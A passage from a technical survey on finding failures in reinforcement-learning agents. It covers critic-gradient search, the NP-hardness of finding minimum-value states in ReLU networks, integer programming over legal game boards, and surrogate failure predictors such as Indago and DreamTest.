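The gradient was more useful when the reference was poor. Another experiment used random designs as both the starting point and the reference, so the penalty could not lead the search to a good design. With λ = 20, the return rose from 27.6 to 37.2 for the Go2, from 0.2 to 18.5 for the humanoid and from 2.3 to 7.0 for Golem. These gains must have come from the critic. With the stricter λ = 100, the Go2 and the humanoid still improved, but Golem's return fell to almost zero.

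They also compared the gradient search with gradient-free methods. All optimised the same penalised estimate, this time from a critic trained on 50 different robots. The table shows the average improvement in true return over ten starting designs.

| Search method | Go2 | Humanoid | Golem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's gradient | 25.6 | 20.5 | 5.2 |
| Best method without gradients | 21.8 | 12.9 | 2.2 |
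| Random search | 8.5 | 1.9 | −0.3 |

Among the methods without gradients, augmented random search, which estimates a slope from pairs of random changes, did best on the Go2. Differential evolution, which recombines existing candidates, did best on the other two. Another method, which combines the critic's gradient with a population of candidates, came close to the plain gradient search on the Go2 (25.0) and the humanoid (18.1).

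The penalty put random search at a severe disadvantage. The search drew 3,200 designs uniformly from the whole space, where the squared distance from the reference averages one third per number. With λ = 100, a typical draw therefore loses about 33 points, while the critic's estimates reach only about 6. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly all random draws are about equally far from the reference, so random search had almost no chance of proposing a design close to it.

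The comparison also provides little evidence about random testing, because every method used the critic to score its candidates and the simulator evaluated only the final designs. It shows that gradients can optimise a critic efficiently in hundreds of dimensions, but not that they find an agent's failures in fewer episodes than random tests would.

### Whether familiar states hide failures

A generative model keeps a search away from inputs that could never occur, as long as the model is good. Olson and colleagues warn that an ordinary encoder and decoder leave "holes" in the latent space, points that decode to unrealistic images. Automated validity checks may not catch these images. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) found that images from generative models passed such checks but could still be invalid to people.

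A critic can also give a realistic image a wrong estimate. In *OGPO* (2026), robot policies trained well with critics that took state variables as input, but failed with critics that took images. The paper suggests that image-based critics learn less accurately and are therefore easier to exploit.

A trust region limits errors caused by moving far from the training data, but a search can also exploit errors closer to it. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied planners that use a learned model of the environment to choose a sequence of actions. The main planner samples many sequences and concentrates on the best ones, without using a gradient. On a task that required moving between two rooms, its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even though the model's predicted results kept improving.

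Limiting every action to the range in the training data reduced the share of solved problems that the planner later lost from 52% to 37%. On a cube-moving task, the share stayed at 16%. The misleading plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

Tian and colleagues also tried to detect bad plans by scoring how unfamiliar their predicted outcomes looked. The best score reached 0.63 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation), but running the plans did expose the failures.

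For a tester, a rollout likewise prevents false alarms, and its outcome can also correct the critic. Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained a language model by following a critic's gradient in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*. As the model changed, they kept refitting part of the critic to the outcomes of new runs. But a rollout cannot reveal a failure from a starting state the search never proposes, such as the driving agent's encounter with a distracted pedestrian.

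The remedies that keep a search near familiar states make this problem worse. Where training data are scarce, the agent has had the least practice and may well fail, but the critic is also least reliable. A generator may be unable to produce such situations, and a trust region may exclude them. A trust region around a single reference also reduces the variety of results. Bohlinger and Peters found that searches from very different bodies ended in similar designs, so a tester using the same approach could keep finding the same failure.

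Testers can instead allow every starting state that the environment permits, however unusual, and judge each one by running it. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where World Models Break* to find situations where a learned model of an environment predicts badly. Each search could run 64 tests on a pool of 12,016 valid candidates. Their method, which combines small changes to the worst cases so far with proposals from the whole space, found a prediction error above a set threshold in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random search.

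Shi and colleagues caution that a valid input may be rare, so a search over valid inputs can show that a failure exists but not how often it will occur. Such a search suits cart-pole, where a few ranges define the permitted starting states. It also works for an agent that sees only images if the tester can vary the simulator's settings and let the simulator render the images.

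## Why descent on a value network gets stuck: the minimum value state problem

Finding the state that a value network rates lowest can be hard even when the network is accurate. In *The Minimum Value State Problem in Actor-Critic Networks*, Velasquez, Alkhouri and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that solves it quickly for every possible network.

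The proof concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are among the most common building blocks of neural networks. A ReLU adds its weighted inputs and a constant called a bias to get a total, z. It then outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of ReLUs divides its input space into regions. The slope of the network's output is constant within each region and can change abruptly at the border.

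### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this depends on whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this result does not settle P versus NP.

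One way to show that a problem is NP-hard is to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. Velasquez and colleagues start from the maximum independent set problem. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some of them. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edge between any two, and the task is to find the largest one. For example, a host faces this problem when inviting as many people as possible without including any two who dislike each other.

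### Turning a graph into a value network

The translation builds a value network from a graph with n vertices:

1. Each vertex gets one input, s, between 0 and 1. An input of 1 means that the vertex is in the set, and 0 means that it is not.
2. Each vertex also gets a ReLU that computes max(0, s − ½) and feeds into the value with weight −1. Choosing a vertex therefore lowers the value by ½.
3. Each edge gets a ReLU that computes max(0, sᵢ + sⱼ − 1) for the vertices at its two ends, with weight n. It outputs 0 unless the two inputs add up to more than 1. Choosing both ends raises the value by n, which outweighs anything gained from choosing them.

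An independent set of k vertices has value −k/2, so larger sets give lower values. The proof also has to show that no other state, including those with fractional inputs, has a lower value than the largest independent set.

The published argument has a gap. Its conclusion, that at the minimum every edge has one end at 1 and the other at 0, is false for a triangle. An independent set in a triangle can contain only one vertex, so the opposite edge has both ends at 0.

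The theorem still holds and can be proved as follows. Only inputs above ½ lower the value, each by its excess over ½. If an edge joins two such vertices, its ReLU outputs the sum of their excesses, which, multiplied by n, at least cancels the amount they took off the value. So only vertices above ½ with no neighbour above ½ can lower the total. These vertices form an independent set, and each lowers the value by at most ½. The lowest possible value is therefore minus half the size of the largest independent set, and a fast method for finding a state with that value would also solve the original problem quickly.

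### Three descents through a small network

A path of three vertices, with edges joining the middle one to both ends, gives a network small enough to follow by hand. It is only an illustration, not a trained critic. With inputs a, b and c, its value is:

v = 3[max(0, a + b − 1) + max(0, b + c − 1)] − [max(0, a − ½) + max(0, b − ½) + max(0, c − ½)]

The largest independent set contains the two ends, so the lowest value is −1, at (1, 0, 1). The table shows clipped gradient steps of size 0.01 from three starting points.

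| Start (a, b, c) | Value at start | Gradient at start | End | Value at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.2 | (3, 5, 3) | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.9) | −0.2 | (2, 6, 2) | (1, 0, 1) | −1 |

From the first start, the search never moves because all five ReLUs output 0.

From the second, the search reaches (0.14, 0.80, 0.14) in two steps. Both edge ReLUs are now off and only the slope in b is nonzero, so the search raises b by 0.01 per step. Once a + b exceeds 1, the edge ReLUs switch on again, and the next step lowers a and c by 0.03 and b by 0.05. The search zigzags for about 50 steps, with b rising overall and a and c falling, until it reaches (0, 1, 0).

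The third start leads to a similar zigzag, but a and c rise while b falls. The search reaches the lowest value after about 20 steps.

### Four ways to stop making progress

The first starting point lies on a plateau, where the gradient is zero, so a larger step size does not help. In this network, the plateau contains every point with all three inputs below ½, which is an eighth of the input space.

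The second search ends in a local minimum. A path from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1) has to pass through b = ½, where the value is at least 0 for any a and c. The search would have to climb by at least 0.5 before it could descend further, and small downhill steps cannot do that.

The limits of the input range can also stop a search while the gradient is still large. At (0, 1, 0), the slope in b is −1, so each step raises b above 1 and clipping returns it to 1. A search from (0.9, 0.2, 0.2) similarly ends at (1, 0, 0.2), with a value of −0.5. There, a has reached its limit, and the slope in c is zero because the value does not change until c passes ½. The gradient therefore does not show that raising c to 1 would lower the value to −1.

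A program that stops only when the gradient is close to zero would keep running at both points. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* that, for ReLU networks in general, the size of the gradient is not a reliable sign that a search has reached an optimum, because the gradient is constant within each region and the optima lie on the borders. They track recent improvements in the value. A tester can do the same and also check whether the test case has moved.

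Reaching the same minimum repeatedly is a problem for testers even when the search works perfectly. With very small steps, about 20.7% of uniformly random starts in this example lead to (1, 0, 1), 12.5% never move, and the other 66.8% end at a value of −0.5. A tester who ran 1,000 descents would find the lowest value about 207 times, but those runs would give only one distinct test case.

Random sampling avoids all four problems but rarely gets close to the minimum. Points with a value of −0.8 or lower fill 0.106% of the input space, so a tester would need about 947 random draws on average to find one. Descent needs about five random starts on average, at a few dozen steps each, which is still clearly less work. But a tester who ran only one descent would miss the minimum about four times out of five.

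### What the proof implies for trained networks

NP-hardness does not explain why these descents got stuck, because the example is easy to solve. Its lowest value lies at a corner of the input space, so a computer could find it by checking eight points. A problem that is hard in general can have many easy instances, and local search can still fail on them.

The proof shows only that some networks are hard to search, and those networks are constructed from graphs rather than trained. It also depends on the ReLUs. If every unit output its weighted sum unchanged, the problem would reduce to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, and computers can solve linear programs quickly.

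The hardness of a network does not always depend on precisely chosen weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP, some networks with one hidden layer stay hard to verify exactly after random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight and bias. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard.

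The running time of an exact search depends heavily on the number of inputs and layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact method that solves a simple problem in every region of a network. Its running time grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d), where n here is the number of hidden units, d the number of inputs and ℓ the number of layers, including the output layer. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption, no method can do much better in the worst case.

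A cart-pole critic with four inputs and one hidden layer of 64 units has at most 679,121 regions, which a computer could check one by one. Adding a second hidden layer of the same size raises the bound to about 64^8, or 280 trillion. Froese and colleagues show that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any constant factor is also NP-hard. The same applies to the minimum, because negating the output turns one problem into the other.

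Exact methods can nevertheless handle some large networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between programs that either prove a property of a network for every input in a given range or find a counterexample. One of the networks has 138 million parameters, although some of its tests change only one pixel. Image transformers are difficult to verify, so for another benchmark the proposers made them shallower and narrower.

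A tester could use such a program to check whether a critic's estimate for any permitted start is below some threshold. If so, the program would return that start as a test case. If not, the tester would have a guarantee about the critic's estimates, but not about the agent's behaviour.

### Solving for a legal board

Gradient steps have a further problem in Go and checkers, where Velasquez and colleagues wanted to find low-value states. Their networks represent a board as a stack of grids, one for each kind of piece, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. A gradient step may put 0.3 of a white piece on a square that already holds 0.6 of a black one. Even after rounding, a square can hold two pieces, or a player who starts with 12 pieces can have 13. The problem is similar to that of the unrealistic Atari screens but stricter, because a single wrong number makes the board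 illegal.

They therefore used an integer linear program. This asks a solver to minimise a weighted sum of variables, subject to constraints that are also weighted sums, with some of the variables restricted to whole numbers. The rules of a board game are easy to write in this form:

- The number of pieces of each kind cannot exceed its limit.
- The entries for any one square, added over all kinds of piece, cannot exceed 1.
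- In checkers, every entry for a white square must be 0, because pieces stand only on the dark squares.
- An ordinary checkers piece cannot stand on the opponent's back row, where it would have become a king.

They added other rules for particular games. The rules listed here exclude impossible arrangements but do not ensure that players could reach the position from the start of a game.

The solver also needs a description of the network. Most layers of a trained network just compute weighted sums, which fit directly, but ReLUs do not. Soltanalian gives a standard exact encoding for a ReLU with total z and output y, where L and U are the lowest and highest values that z can take:

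y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U × a, y ≤ z − L × (1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

If a is 1, these constraints force y to equal z, and if a is 0, they force y to equal 0. Each ReLU that can switch on or off needs its own a, which doubles the number of possible combinations. The network for Go and checkers had over 100,000 ReLUs. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, note that coefficients such as L and U grow exponentially with the number of layers. Larger coefficients make the constraints looser, so the solver can rule out fewer combinations early.

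Velasquez and colleagues gave up exactness for speed by keeping y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z but dropping the two upper limits and the variable a. To stop the solver from making y too large, they added the ReLU outputs to the quantity being minimised. Only the board entries still had to be whole numbers, and the solver found low-value boards in under a minute.

The solver now minimises the network's estimate plus the ReLU outputs, and these two goals can conflict. In the three-vertex example, each vertex ReLU lowers the value by its output, so adding that output to the objective cancels the reduction. The objective is then four times the sum of the edge ReLUs, which is 0 for every independent set. The solver could therefore return (0, 0, 0), with a value of 0, as readily as (1, 0, 1), with a value of −1.

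The Go and checkers networks have different weights, so the conflict may be milder for them. Velasquez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee finding the minimum, but a tester can run each board through the real network to see how low its estimated value is.

### Would an exact minimum be better?

An exact solver finds the lowest estimate, which is useful only if the estimate is accurate. *CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) compared exact and approximate search on a related problem. It trained simulated robots with a Q-network, using either an exact integer program or gradient ascent to find the action with the highest estimate in each state.

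On a one-legged robot with a medium action range, training with the exact solver gave an average return of 411.7, against 341.7 with gradient ascent. On a humanoid with the wider of two action ranges, the exact solver did worse, averaging 460.2 against 622.8. Each average covers ten training runs, and returns varied widely between runs. Ryu and colleagues suspect that their small network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, could not represent the humanoid's values accurately, so finding the network's true maximum hindered learning. The exact solver was also the slowest method they tried.

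Gradient search can also have an advantage on larger networks. Tong and colleagues compared gradient searches with a method that solves a linear program in one region after another, on networks with random weights. After two hours, the linear programming method was ahead on the smallest networks, but gradient searches that jumped to a nearby point when progress stalled did better as the networks grew.

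### Training on the low-value boards

Velasquez and colleagues used their boards to train agents rather than to count failures. The agents learned checkers and 7-by-7 Go by playing against themselves for a million moves. Some trained with PPO and others with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations before each move.

For each algorithm, one agent began every game from the usual opening position. The other began every third game from a low-value board and used those games to train a second network. The solver produced five boards at a time, using the latest weights for each batch so that the boards reflected the agent's changing estimates. When the two agents later played each other, every game began from the usual position. The agent with two networks followed the network that gave the current position the higher value.

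With PPO, this agent won 14.9% more games than its conventional opponent, averaged over 16 evaluation rounds. With tree search, it won 15.9% more over nine rounds. If the first figure means 1.149 wins for every loss, the agent won about 53.5% of the games that had a winner.

The gain is modest and may not come from the low values, because the improved agent had two networks instead of one and had practised from a wider variety of positions. A fairer comparison would give the other agent a second network too, and train it on random legal boards. Velasquez and colleagues say that the conditions under which their method helps are not well understood.

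### Lost positions and real faults

A low-value board is not necessarily evidence of a flaw in the agent. In the checkers example from Velasquez and colleagues, Black is to move but has fewer pieces, and White holds the main diagonal and the edges of the board. A low estimate for Black is probably correct, and even a perfect player might lose from that position. Such a loss would not count as a failure under the definition used for cart-pole.

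Searching for the minimum makes this problem worse, because a good critic's estimates are lowest for hopeless positions. A tester learns more from positions that a strong player could save but the agent would lose. Correct estimates for this agent would be just as low for those positions, so the tester cannot tell the two kinds apart from the critic's output alone.

A tester could require both sides to have the same number of pieces, which takes one line in an integer program. This would remove the most lopsided boards, but a player with as many pieces as its opponent can still be in a lost position. The tester would still need a second, stronger player to try the same board, as in Kang and colleagues' validity check.

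## Predicting failures from training data: from adversarial value functions to DreamTest

A critic predicts return, which is only an indirect guide to failure. A tester can instead train a separate network to predict whether the agent will fail from a given start, and search its predictions for likely failures before running any episodes. Such a network is a surrogate, a model that predicts the outcome of a test case without running the agent.

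A surrogate needs examples of failure to learn from, and a good agent produces very few. But the agent failed often during training, and its training log can record the starting configuration and outcome of every episode. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues used such logs to find failures in a simulated car and in the humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Two later systems, Indago and DreamTest, developed the idea further.

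### The adversarial value function

The predictor estimates the probability of failure from a start x:

f(x) = P(failure | x)

Uesato and colleagues call this an adversarial value function. It is the value function of an imaginary opponent whose reward is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise, with no discounting.

Learning f from the finished humanoid would take too long because it rarely falls. The researchers therefore trained the predictor on episodes from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. Each record contains the start, the outcome and a description θ of the agent at the time, including how far it had been trained. For the humanoid, θ also includes the amount of random noise in its actions. The researchers left out episodes from the beginning of training, when the agent fails so often that the outcome gives little information about the start.

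A simplified case shows why this helps. Suppose the failure probability is g(x) × h(θ), where g measures how difficult the start x is and h measures how unreliable the agent θ is. If an earlier version fails once in 1,000 episodes and the final one once in 100,000, running each for 100,000 episodes gives about 100 failures from the earlier version and about one from the final version. The network can learn g from the 100 failures. Its estimate of h for the final agent will be poor, but this does not affect the search, because h multiplies every start's score by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

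Real failure probabilities do not split this neatly, but the method still works if the earlier agents' failures are related to the final agent's.

### Ranking random candidates

To find a failure, the tester draws many random starts, scores them with the predictor and runs the agent only from the one with the highest score. If the agent passes, the tester draws a new batch. Uesato and colleagues used batches of 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid.

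The search picked the highest-scoring candidate from a random batch instead of looking for the highest possible score, because the maximum is hard to find and may turn out to be a prediction error. Picking from a batch exploits such errors less aggressively. But batches ten times as large found failures faster, reducing the median number of episodes before a failure from 5 to 3 for driving and from 33 to 11 for the humanoid.

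In the driving task, 12 numbers describe the shape of a track, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. The humanoid starts in a standing pose and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. These poses came from successful episodes of a separately trained agent, so each one is probably survivable. The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure, as the median and range over five agents.

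| Task | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Ranking by predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | No failures found | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

In the median case, ranking needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The speedup is smaller because the predictor must be trained. For the humanoid, random testing would take 77 hours, while the guided method would take 70 minutes of training and six minutes of search, making it about 61 times faster.

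The replay method reruns the starts that caused failures during training, most recent first. It often found failures in the humanoid agents, but one of the five passed every replayed start. The driving agents had trained on sharper turns than the test tracks contain, so fewer than 20 of the tracks they had failed could occur in the test distribution, and they now passed all of those. The predictor still found failures in these cases, so it must have learned something more general than which starts had caused failures in training.

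### Estimating the failure rate

Guided tests favour difficult starts, so the share that fail is much higher than the agent's real failure rate. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which gives less weight to failures from starts that the search favours. They draw a random start and run it with probability √f(x), otherwise discarding it. After T episodes, the estimated failure rate is:

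p̂ = Z × (1/T) × Σ C / √f(x)

Here C is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and Z is the average of √f over a large set of random starts, which can be computed without running any episodes. If f is 0.25 for one start and 0.0001 for another, the tester runs the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.01. The tester is 50 times as likely to run the first, so its failures get one-fiftieth the weight.

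The estimate is right on average for any predictor that never outputs zero, but it varies widely if the predictor is poor. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the guided method needed 750 episodes for driving, compared with 11,000 for random search. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 compared with 510,000. This 34-fold reduction is far smaller than the 3,100-fold reduction for finding one failure, because an accurate rate has to reflect every common kind of failure.

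Uesato and colleagues also used these estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training. In the median of five runs, the version chosen by random testing fell once in 30,000 episodes, while the one chosen using the guided estimates fell once in 100,000. The last version saved fell once in 50,000, so later versions were not always more reliable.

### Indago: changing configurations to raise the prediction

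Ranking can only choose among the random candidates it draws. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, describe Indago, a tool that changes candidates step by step to raise their predicted chance of failure. They tested it on three tasks:

- In Parking, a car has to reach a given spot without hitting parked cars. The configuration has 24 numbers, which give the target spot, the car's position and heading, and which of the 20 spots are occupied.
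- In Humanoid, a walking robot has to stay up for 300 steps. The configuration consists of 47 joint positions and velocities.
- In Driving, a car steers by camera along a road described by 12 pairs of commands and values, such as a left turn three units long.

Indago's classifier takes only the configuration as input, not the agent's version. Failures are rare in the log, so its training gives them extra weight. The classifier is not very accurate. In Parking, only 24% of the configurations it flagged had failed, and it caught only 17% of all failures. Biagiola and Tonella argue that it can still guide a search, which only requires predicting which changes make failure more likely.

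One of Indago's two search methods is a hill climber, a form of local search:

1. It starts from a seed, which is either a random configuration or one that the agent failed during training.
2. It makes several changed copies, keeping only valid ones.
3. The classifier scores the copies and the current configuration.
4. The one with the highest score becomes the current configuration.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until its time runs out, after 5 seconds in Parking and Humanoid or 30 in Driving. Only then does the agent run, from the final configuration.

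The other method is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of configurations. It picks high-scoring pairs, swaps parts between them, mutates the resulting configurations and keeps the best. To avoid stagnation, it also replaces the worst members with new seeds.

### How the saliency gradient differs from a critic's

Both methods can choose their changes at random or by saliency, a measure of how strongly each input affects a network's output. Indago computes the gradient of the predicted failure with respect to the configuration, then changes the number with the steepest slope in the direction that raises the prediction. The gradient does not determine the size of the change. For example, if the car's heading has the steepest slope in a parking configuration and that slope is positive, Indago would increase the heading.

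DRLFuzz follows the gradient of a Q-network, which shows how the expected return changes with the state the agent observes. Indago uses the gradient of a failure classifier, which shows how the predicted chance of failure changes with the test configuration. Indago therefore works in Driving, where the agent sees only images but a short list of numbers defines the road. It also needs only the training log, not the agent's weights. Because the classifier learns from pass and fail labels, it can predict failures that do not lower the reward.

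A critic has advantages too, since it learns from the reward at every step, whereas the classifier gets one label per episode, from an agent that keeps changing. Saliency can also mislead when an input number only identifies an option. Indago numbers the target parking spots from 1 to 20, so the gradient with respect to this number is useful only if neighbouring spots are similarly difficult.

### Failures and diversity in Indago's experiments

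Each method proposed 100 test cases per task. The table shows the average number that failed, over ten runs. Both searches used saliency.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking random candidates | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climber, random seeds | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climber, failure seeds | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm, random seeds | 8 | 1 | 5 |
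| Genetic algorithm, failure seeds | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Biagiola and Tonella report that the hill climber with failure seeds found 50% more failures than ranking, averaged over the tasks. They also resumed training on the failing configurations and found that the agents could learn to pass them, so the failures were valid.

Much of the improvement came from the seeds. With random seeds, neither search in the table beat ranking in Parking or Driving. In Parking, replaying old failures without search found more than either method.

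To measure diversity, the researchers grouped the failures into clusters by how the agent moved. Failures from the hill climber with failure seeds covered 66% of these clusters in Parking, 80% in Humanoid and 100% in Driving, compared with 41%, 25% and 75% for ranking. The genetic algorithm found more failures, but they were often alike. Its 42 failures in Driving scored 98% for evenness across clusters of roads but only 13% across clusters of behaviour, because the car mostly went off the road in the same way.

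Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, added diversity as a second goal. Their tool, Indago-Nexus, scores each candidate by its predicted failure and its distance from the tests already chosen, then picks a compromise. When the population stops improving, the tool saves its choice and starts a new population. In Parking, it found a median of 10 failures, against 14.5 for Indago's genetic algorithm, but its failures covered seven behaviour clusters instead of five. In Driving, it covered 5.5 clusters instead of three, while in Humanoid both tools covered only one. Indago-Nexus also starts from known failures.

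### Outdated labels

*DreamTest* points out two flaws in earlier evaluations, one of which is that labels in the training log can be out of date because the agent kept learning after they were recorded. The researchers reran logged configurations with the final agents for the same three tasks. They call the driving task DonkeyCar, after its simulator.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
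| Configurations rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failed in training, pass now | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Passed in training, fail now | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate with old labels | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate with new labels | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |

Only 2% to 10% of the labels changed, but failures are rare, so the changes affect a large share of them. The figures imply that the final agents passed about 60% of the recorded failures in Parking and Humanoid, and nearly 40% in DonkeyCar.

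Learning does not explain all of these changes. Agents take some random actions during training, and the Humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators are themselves partly random, so some outcomes could change even if the same agent ran again. In Humanoid, almost as many labels changed in one direction as in the other, which suggests that chance caused many of the changes.

### Finding the same failures again

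The other flaw affects searches that start from known failures. Indago's hill climber keeps its current configuration if none of the changed copies scores higher. The classifier has learned to give high scores to recorded failures, so a seed may already score higher than everything near it, in which case the search returns it unchanged. If the agent fails from it again, the count goes up by one, although that failure was already in the log.

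*DreamTest* therefore counts only novel failures, those whose configuration differs from every recorded failure after each number is rounded to four decimal places. This excludes exact copies but not near-copies. In Humanoid, each number can vary by 0.03 either way, so moving one joint by 0.0002 makes an old fall count as novel. *DreamTest* also compares how many clusters of behaviour the novel failures cover.

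### DreamTest's imagined episodes

Indago's classifier goes straight from a configuration to a prediction. DreamTest uses a world model, a network that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions, to imagine the episode first:

1. A network turns the configuration into the starting state of an imagined episode. This state is a list of numbers inside the model, not a state of the simulator.
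2. The model predicts what the agent will do next. It has learned this by imitating the actions in the log, so it does not need to run the agent's policy.
3. It combines the action, the current state and the configuration to predict the next state, with some randomness.
4. It estimates the probability d that the episode ends at this step, and a score y between 0 and 1 for whether such an ending would be a failure.
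5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

The model also learns to predict the agent's observations and rewards, so it can learn from every step of a passing episode. This gives it much more training data than one label per episode would.

To score a rollout, DreamTest weights each y by the probability that the episode ends at that step:

score = Σ (probability of reaching step t) × dₜ × yₜ

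Suppose an imagined episode has three steps, with d values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and y values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. It ends at these steps with probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so its score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.045 = 0.425. The final score for a configuration is the average over several rollouts.

### Does imagining the episode help?

A common measure of how well a model predicts rare events is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the model ranks failures near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores the same as the failure rate. With the new labels, DreamTest scored 0.120 in Parking, 0.198 in Humanoid and 0.422 in DonkeyCar, while the best of five simpler surrogates scored 0.061, 0.177 and 0.304. DreamTest's score in Parking is low, but more than eight times that of a random ranking.

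In an ablation, the researchers kept the trained world model but predicted failure directly from its representation of the configuration, without imagining an episode. The score fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 in Parking, but only from 0.210 to 0.205 in Humanoid. They suggest that the humanoid's starting posture largely determines whether it will fall, whereas the outcome of a drive depends on what happens along the road.

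Stopping the imagined episodes halfway also lowered the scores, to 0.126 in Parking, 0.115 in Humanoid and 0.293 in DonkeyCar. Using one rollout instead of several had its largest effect in DonkeyCar, where the score fell by 0.110. These ablations used the old labels, so they measure how well each version predicts the failures recorded in the log rather than the final agent's failures.

The imagined episodes do not have to be exact, because the search uses only the ranking of the failure scores. In DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes drives on past the point where the real one crashed, which lowers the scores but can leave their ranking unchanged.

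### Novel failures under the corrected count

Each method then proposed 50 test cases. The table shows the number of novel failures, averaged over ten runs. Ranking chose from 3,000 random candidates, while the other two searches started from known failures. The classifier is the same type as Indago's. The groups of ten average the predictions of their separately trained models.

| Predictor | Search | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
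|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | Ranking | 2.0 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| One classifier | Genetic algorithm | 5.4 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| One classifier | Hill climber | 4.8 | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| One DreamTest model | Ranking | 4.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| One DreamTest model | Genetic algorithm | 9.7 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| One DreamTest model | Hill climber | 10.2 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Ten DreamTest models | Ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
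| Ten DreamTest models | Genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Ten DreamTest models | Hill climber | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |

The best results with ten models were 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 for DreamTest and 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for any other type, although the difference in Humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one novel failure in Parking and DonkeyCar and at most four in Humanoid. Indago-Nexus, which the researchers could run only in Parking, found 5.7.

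In Humanoid, averaging ten models mattered more than imagining episodes. Ten classifiers with the hill climber found 17.6 novel failures, while a single DreamTest model found at most 12.7. This agrees with the ablation, in which imagination made almost no difference for this task.

No search method was best in every environment. With ten DreamTest models, the hill climber clearly did best in Parking, ranking did best in DonkeyCar, and the three methods were about equal in Humanoid.

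The genetic algorithm's result in DonkeyCar shows how much the old way of counting failures, which included copies from the log, can mislead. With ten DreamTest models, 36.8 of its 50 test cases failed on average, about three times the 12.2 for ranking. But 33.0 of those failures were exact copies from the log, and the remaining 3.8 covered only 1.1 clusters of behaviour, compared with 4.8 for ranking.

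The search can stagnate in this way while still succeeding by its own measure. The researchers suspect that DreamTest located a dense group of failures around a known road so precisely that the population stayed there. Less accurate surrogates gave noisier scores, which may have helped the search move elsewhere.

To compare diversity, the researchers divided the behaviours into from 2 to 40 clusters and counted how many each method reached. With ranking, DreamTest covered the most clusters at almost every setting in Parking and Humanoid. In DonkeyCar, several other surrogates covered more when the clusters were broad, and DreamTest led only when they were narrower.

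### What prediction costs

One DreamTest model takes about 20 minutes to train for Parking or Humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar. A classifier takes less than ten minutes. Training ten models multiplies the compute time, but a tester can reuse them as long as the agent stays the same.

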